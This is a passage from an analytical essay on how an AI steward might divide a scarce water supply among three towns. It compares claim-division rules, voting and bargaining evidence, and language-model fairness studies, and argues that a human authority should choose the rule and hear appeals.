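Many people in the surveys chose more equal divisions when there was less to share. The learned policy did the opposite, favouring the players who returned the most when the pool was low, because they could refill it. Giving a town more water cannot refill the reservoir, so the steward has no such reason to favour anyone in a drought.

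Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review related work, including the AI Economist, a planner that set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. The simulated taxpayers learned to reduce their taxes by moving income between years. Tacchetti and colleagues caution that such results are only as reliable as the simulated people. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to networks in which each player has a local pool and the planner controls only how each pool's resources are shared. In all these projects, the designers chose the goal, whether votes, total earnings or a mixture of output and equality, and no planner had to honour claims that existed before the game began.

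### Should a model match the average person?

Many of the language-model studies score a model by how closely it agrees with people. This is a sensible measure for predicting what people will accept, but it is disputed as a standard for what a model should do.

Averaging residents' preferred divisions can produce a division that none of them favours. Suppose half the residents of the three towns favour equal awards and half favour equal losses. With 200 units to divide, the average of their preferred divisions is 33⅓, 58⅓ and 108⅓. Town A gets exactly its proportional award, although no resident supports the proportional rule. A steward that averaged the two rules every year would also have trouble when forecasts were revised or towns collected their water at different times. The average treats equal claims equally and is scale invariant, but it is not one of Moulin's three rules, so by his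 theorem it must violate consistency or one of the composition axioms.

Matching the most common answer avoids this problem but hides disagreement. Han and colleagues found that models agreed with people most when people agreed with one another. A single accuracy score therefore reveals little about contested cases, where advice matters most. When the researchers trained Phi-4 on human answers, it improved on some questions mainly by repeating the most common response. Dickerson and colleagues argue that when several options are reasonable, a model that always gives the same answer makes one look authoritative and the decision harder to contest.

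But a steward cannot reproduce the full range of opinion either. If it chose a rule at random each year, with odds that reflected public support, Town A might get 66⅔ units one year and nothing the next, even if claims and supply stayed the same. Variety is useful when a model advises the authority on which rule to adopt, but once the authority has adopted one, the towns need the steward to apply it consistently. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one strict rule may be easy to audit, though they worry that many systems with the same rule would all reject the same divisions.

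It is also unclear whose judgments should count. The human answers in Han and colleagues' study come mostly from the United States and Canada. Koster and colleagues proposed majority voting in 2022 because people disagree about values, but a policy that wins 54.5 per cent of the votes has almost half the voters against it.

Finally, people can be wrong about what is fair. Han and colleagues do not claim that any single standard of fairness is correct, so a model stricter than most people is not necessarily mistaken, although its strictness could block agreements that everyone involved would have accepted. Similarly, whether Claude 3.5 Haiku was wrong to favour patients with fewer dependents in the kidney study depends on whether having dependents strengthens a person's claim to a kidney, and we cannot settle that by counting people's answers.

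## Who should choose the rule

With 200 units in the reservoir, Town A gets 66⅔ units under equal awards, 33⅓ under the proportional rule and nothing under equal losses, so whoever picks the rule has more influence over A's water than whoever applies it. The rule could come from existing law, the towns, a compromise between rules, or the steward's own view of which axioms matter most.

### Following law or an existing agreement

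If a statute or contract names a rule, the steward has a strong reason to apply it. Farmers in Town B may have relied on that rule when deciding how many trees to plant, and residents know which officials to blame if it works badly. A steward that substituted a rule it preferred would be making a decision that nobody had authorized it to make.

OpenAI takes a similar position for its models in general. Its Model Spec describes how it wants them to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would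 be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

However, the law often doesn't specify a rule. An order to "share the shortage fairly" would give the steward no method for dividing the supply. Detailed sources can also conflict. Rabbi Nathan's ruling divides 200 units into 50, 75 and 75, while Maimonides, working in the same legal tradition, would give each town 66⅔. And a lawful rule can be a bad one. A steward ordered to use equal losses can tell the authority that Town A will have nothing to drink, but in a legal system that works, the authority should decide whether to change the rule.

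### Letting the towns vote

The authority could instead ask the towns. *A strategic approach to bankruptcy problems based on the TAL family* (Bouwhuis, Borm and Hendrickx, 2024) studies a simple method in which each claimant names a number between 0 and 1, and the average becomes the θ of the Talmud family, where 0 means equal losses and 1 means equal awards. A, the smallest claimant, can safely name 1 because a higher average never hurts it, and C, the largest, can safely name 0 because a lower average never hurts it. With only two claimants, these choices average one half, which gives the Talmud division. The paper proves that every equilibrium between two claimants gives this division.

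With three towns, the result depends on B. Suppose the reservoir holds 200 units, A names 1 and C names 0. B's award is 66⅔ if the average is one third, rises to 80 at an average of 0.4, and then falls. B therefore names 0.2 to bring the average to 0.4, and the towns receive 40, 80 and 80. The vote also has an equilibrium in which all three towns name 1 and get 66⅔ each. No town can change that result alone, because the average would still be at least two thirds, which produces an equal split.

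One of the examples in the paper is the towns' problem with a supply of 400, except that every figure is one and a half times as large. In the towns' units, B has two equally good choices:

| B names | Average | Awards to A, B, C | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⅓ | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ | equal losses |
| 1 | ⅔ | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 | proportional |

Any number in between would give B less. So B, which gets 133⅓ units either way, decides whether another 33⅓ go to A or to C. A and C would each have a reason to pay B for its vote.

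The outcome also depends on how the steward combines the votes. Suppose A and B share 125 units, and each votes for the extreme it prefers, equal awards for A and equal losses for B. If the steward averages the two parameters, A gets 50 and B gets 75. If it averages the awards that the two rules would give, A gets 37½ and B gets 87½.

### Majorities and bargains

Under a simple majority vote on the division itself, A and B could take 100 units each and leave C with nothing. In *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, Merkel and Vanberg tested whether people do this when everyone has a claim. They had 198 students in Heidelberg earn points in a quiz and then bargain in groups of three over a pot worth €5 per point. Everyone proposed a division and voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked at random which proposal counted. That proposal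 needed two votes to pass in some sessions and three in others. The pot shrank by 20 per cent after each failure.

Standard theory predicts that under majority rule, a proposer who cares only about money will keep 73 per cent, give 27 per cent to one partner and exclude the other. But 84 per cent of the students' first-round proposals under majority rule gave all three members a real share. When everyone had contributed equally, only 11 per cent of proposals left someone out, compared with 66 per cent in an earlier experiment where nobody had earned the money. Under both voting rules, most proposals fell between an equal split and a split in proportion to points.

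The voting rule still made a difference. When two students had each earned 20 per cent of the points and the third had earned 60 per cent, the average proposals were:

| Proposer | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Earned 20% | 31 for self, 29 for the other small contributor, 40 for the large one | 26, 25, 49 |
| Earned 60% | 55 for self, 25 and 20 for the small contributors | 53, 24, 23 |

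Small contributors asked for more equality than large ones did, and still more when they could outvote the large contributor. Under majority voting, 90 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 83 per cent under unanimity.

This is somewhat encouraging for an authority that wants the towns to vote. But the towns would vote every year, and the share of proposals that left someone out rose to 25 per cent in the last four of the twelve games. Also, unlike Town C, none of the students was owed a fixed amount, because they were dividing something they had produced together.

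The authority would also have to decide how many votes each town gets. If each town has one vote and the reservoir holds 400 units, A and B can impose equal awards on C, since both get more under that rule than under the other two main rules. If residents vote instead, and the towns' populations are proportional to their claims, C has half the votes and needs only a few supporters in the other towns to win. Choosing the voters therefore raises again the question of whether towns or people should count equally. Requiring unanimity would prevent any town from being outvoted, but the towns would then have to bargain, which favours whichever can wait longest.

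Theorists have shown that negotiation can lead to almost any of the rules in this literature. To support the rules of the Talmud family, Moreno-Ternero, Tsay and Yeh (2022) designed a game in which claimants negotiate in pairs, described in *Strategic justifications of the TAL family of rules for bankruptcy problems*. Zumer and colleagues list many other games, including three versions of "I cut, you choose" that lead to equal awards, equal losses and the Talmud rule respectively. As in the Alicante experiments, whoever designs the procedure can often predict the rule. So even when a negotiation looks reasonable, the fact that it produced a rule is weak evidence that the rule is fair.

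If the towns sent AI systems to negotiate for them, money could also matter. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and discusses auctions as a fairer way for AI agents to settle competing requests. For the towns, an auction would mostly move the choice of rule to an earlier stage, when the authority decides how much special currency to issue each town. If the towns received currency in proportion to their claims and spent it all on water at a single price, they would get their proportional awards. If they received equal amounts of currency, they would each get 66⅔ units.

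### Splitting the difference

A steward faced with good arguments for both equal awards and equal losses might use the average described earlier, which gives towns A, B and C 33⅓, 58⅓ and 108⅓ of the 200 units. That average is not consistent. If C collects its water first and the steward applies the same method to the remaining 91⅔ units, equal awards would give A and B 45.8 each, and equal losses would give everything to B. The average is then 22.9 for A and 68.8 for B, so A gets over 10 units less because C collected first.

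Averaging also fails when the forecast is wrong. If 400 units arrive at once, towns A, B and C get 66⅔, 141⅔ and 191⅔. If they arrive in two instalments of 200, the totals are 66⅔, 129⅙ and 204⅙, so the delay shifts 12½ units from B to C. The average also depends on which rules are on the list. If someone persuaded the steward to include a rule that always serves the largest claim first, the awards from 200 units would change to 22.2, 38.9 and 138.9.

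A compromise can avoid the first of these problems if it is built into the rule. For example, the fixed floor that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose is a consistent compromise between proportional division and equal awards. The vote on θ also avoids the problem, provided the towns vote once and keep the value they chose. If A and B voted again after C had collected its 80 units, their awards would change from 40 and 80 to 50 and 70.

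People's intuitions about compromise offer some help. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked Americans to choose among health proposals that affected three groups differently. In one example, a proposal would save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third $1, while another would save each group $51. Adding the benefits favours the first proposal, 203 to 153. Multiplying them favours the second, 132,651 to 10,201. When the two methods disagreed, 54 per cent of answers matched the product and 17 per cent the sum. With charts to help, 67 to 76 per cent matched the product.

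This preference for multiplication fits the survey evidence against leaving a claimant with nothing, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. 

Applying the method to the water, though, also requires a decision about how to weight the towns, because the method does not determine which weights are right. Every division totals 200, so the sum of the awards cannot distinguish the rules. The product of the three awards is largest when they are equal. But if each town's award is weighted by its claim, much as the method can weight groups by size, the product is largest under proportional division.

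The study also tested language models, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 did best. It favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in one set of problems where both methods recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it no more often than chance unless the prompt described how to calculate the product. These results are too old to show how a current steward would compromise.

### Leaving it to the steward

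The authority is better placed than the steward to choose the rule, even though a capable steward has no stake in the water and may foresee problems, such as claim-splitting, that voters overlook. The steward could adopt the rule whose axioms it found most convincing, but the theorems only show what follows from the axioms. Equal treatment, composition up and truncation together require equal awards, while self-duality and composition up require proportions. To decide between them, the steward would have to judge whether C's claim to water that the reservoir does not hold should count, which depends on what the authority promised.

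Current models' answers to questions about fairness also shift with the wording, so a new prompt or a software update could change how much water each town gets without any public decision. If the same model managed hundreds of reservoirs, its answers would become a policy that no legislature had adopted.

Developers do expect models to use some judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says models need to handle situations their instructions don't explicitly cover while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind the new version: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these values determines a division rule. Human agency, which means strengthening people's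 ability to understand and choose for themselves, suggests the steward should show the authority what each rule would do. Care and harm minimization suggest it should draw attention to A's drinking water.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Dividing scarce resources among valid claims is one such case, because every division leaves somebody with a justified complaint.

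The steward may still have to act before the authority replies. One cautious option is to release to each town the smallest amount it would get under any rule the authority is still considering. If the choice is between equal awards and proportions, the steward can immediately release 33⅓ units to A, 66⅔ to B and 66⅔ to C, and hold back the other 33⅓ until the authority decides whether they go to A or C. If equal losses is also under consideration, A's immediate share is zero, so the authority would need to issue a temporary order for drinking water.

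### Certifying the claims

Whoever controls the list of claims can affect the division as much as whoever chooses the rule. Under proportional division, an official could give A 66⅔ of the 200 units by recording its claim as 250 instead of 100. This is a good reason to have someone other than the steward certify the claims, and to close the list before anyone knows how much water there will be.

The certifier must coordinate with whoever chooses the rule. Zumer and colleagues warn that a court may destroy the incentive to report truthfully if it decides how much proof to demand without considering the division rule. They also mention a result by Dagan and others about taxation. When people know one another's incomes but the planner does not, the planner can carry out any tax method by having everyone report everyone's income, provided it can detect overstatements. Neighbouring towns may also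 know more about one another's entitlements than a distant authority does, so the certifier should let each town inspect and challenge the others' entries.

### Announcing the rule and hearing appeals

Announcing the rule before the season lets the towns plan, and makes it harder for officials to pick whichever rule suits a favoured town once they know the reservoir level. But it does not make the towns impartial, because some can tell in advance which rule suits them. Town A does at least as well under equal awards as under the other two main rules at every level of supply, so it can lobby for equal awards without a forecast.

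Publishing the rule can let a town exploit it. If the authority announces equal awards in January and closes the list of claimants in March, C has two months to register its neighbourhoods as separate claimants. The authority should therefore close the list before it announces the rule. The announcement also has to include the formula and the procedure for late rain.

A town might appeal because the steward made an arithmetic mistake, because its recorded claim is wrong, or because it objects to the rule. The arithmetic is the easiest to check, although under equal awards the authority would have to publish every claim so that towns could check it.

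Corrections to claims are harder because they change everyone's award. Suppose the steward has delivered proportional awards of 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100 units when B proves that its claim was really 250. The correct awards are 30.8, 76.9 and 92.3, but A and C may already have used the extra water. If the steward had held back 20 units until the deadline for appeals, it would have delivered 30, 60 and 90 at first. It could then have given B 16.9 units from the reserve, C 2.3 and A 0.8, and nobody would have had to return anything. A larger reserve allows for larger corrections but leaves the towns with less water until the deadline.

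Objections to the rule itself should go to the authority, and a successful objection should normally take effect the following season. Otherwise, whichever town did worst would have a reason to reopen the choice every year. An exception for drinking water makes sense, because A's residents cannot wait a year. In every case, the person who hears the appeal should be able to overrule the steward. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute for that person, because it could easily repeat the steward's mistake.
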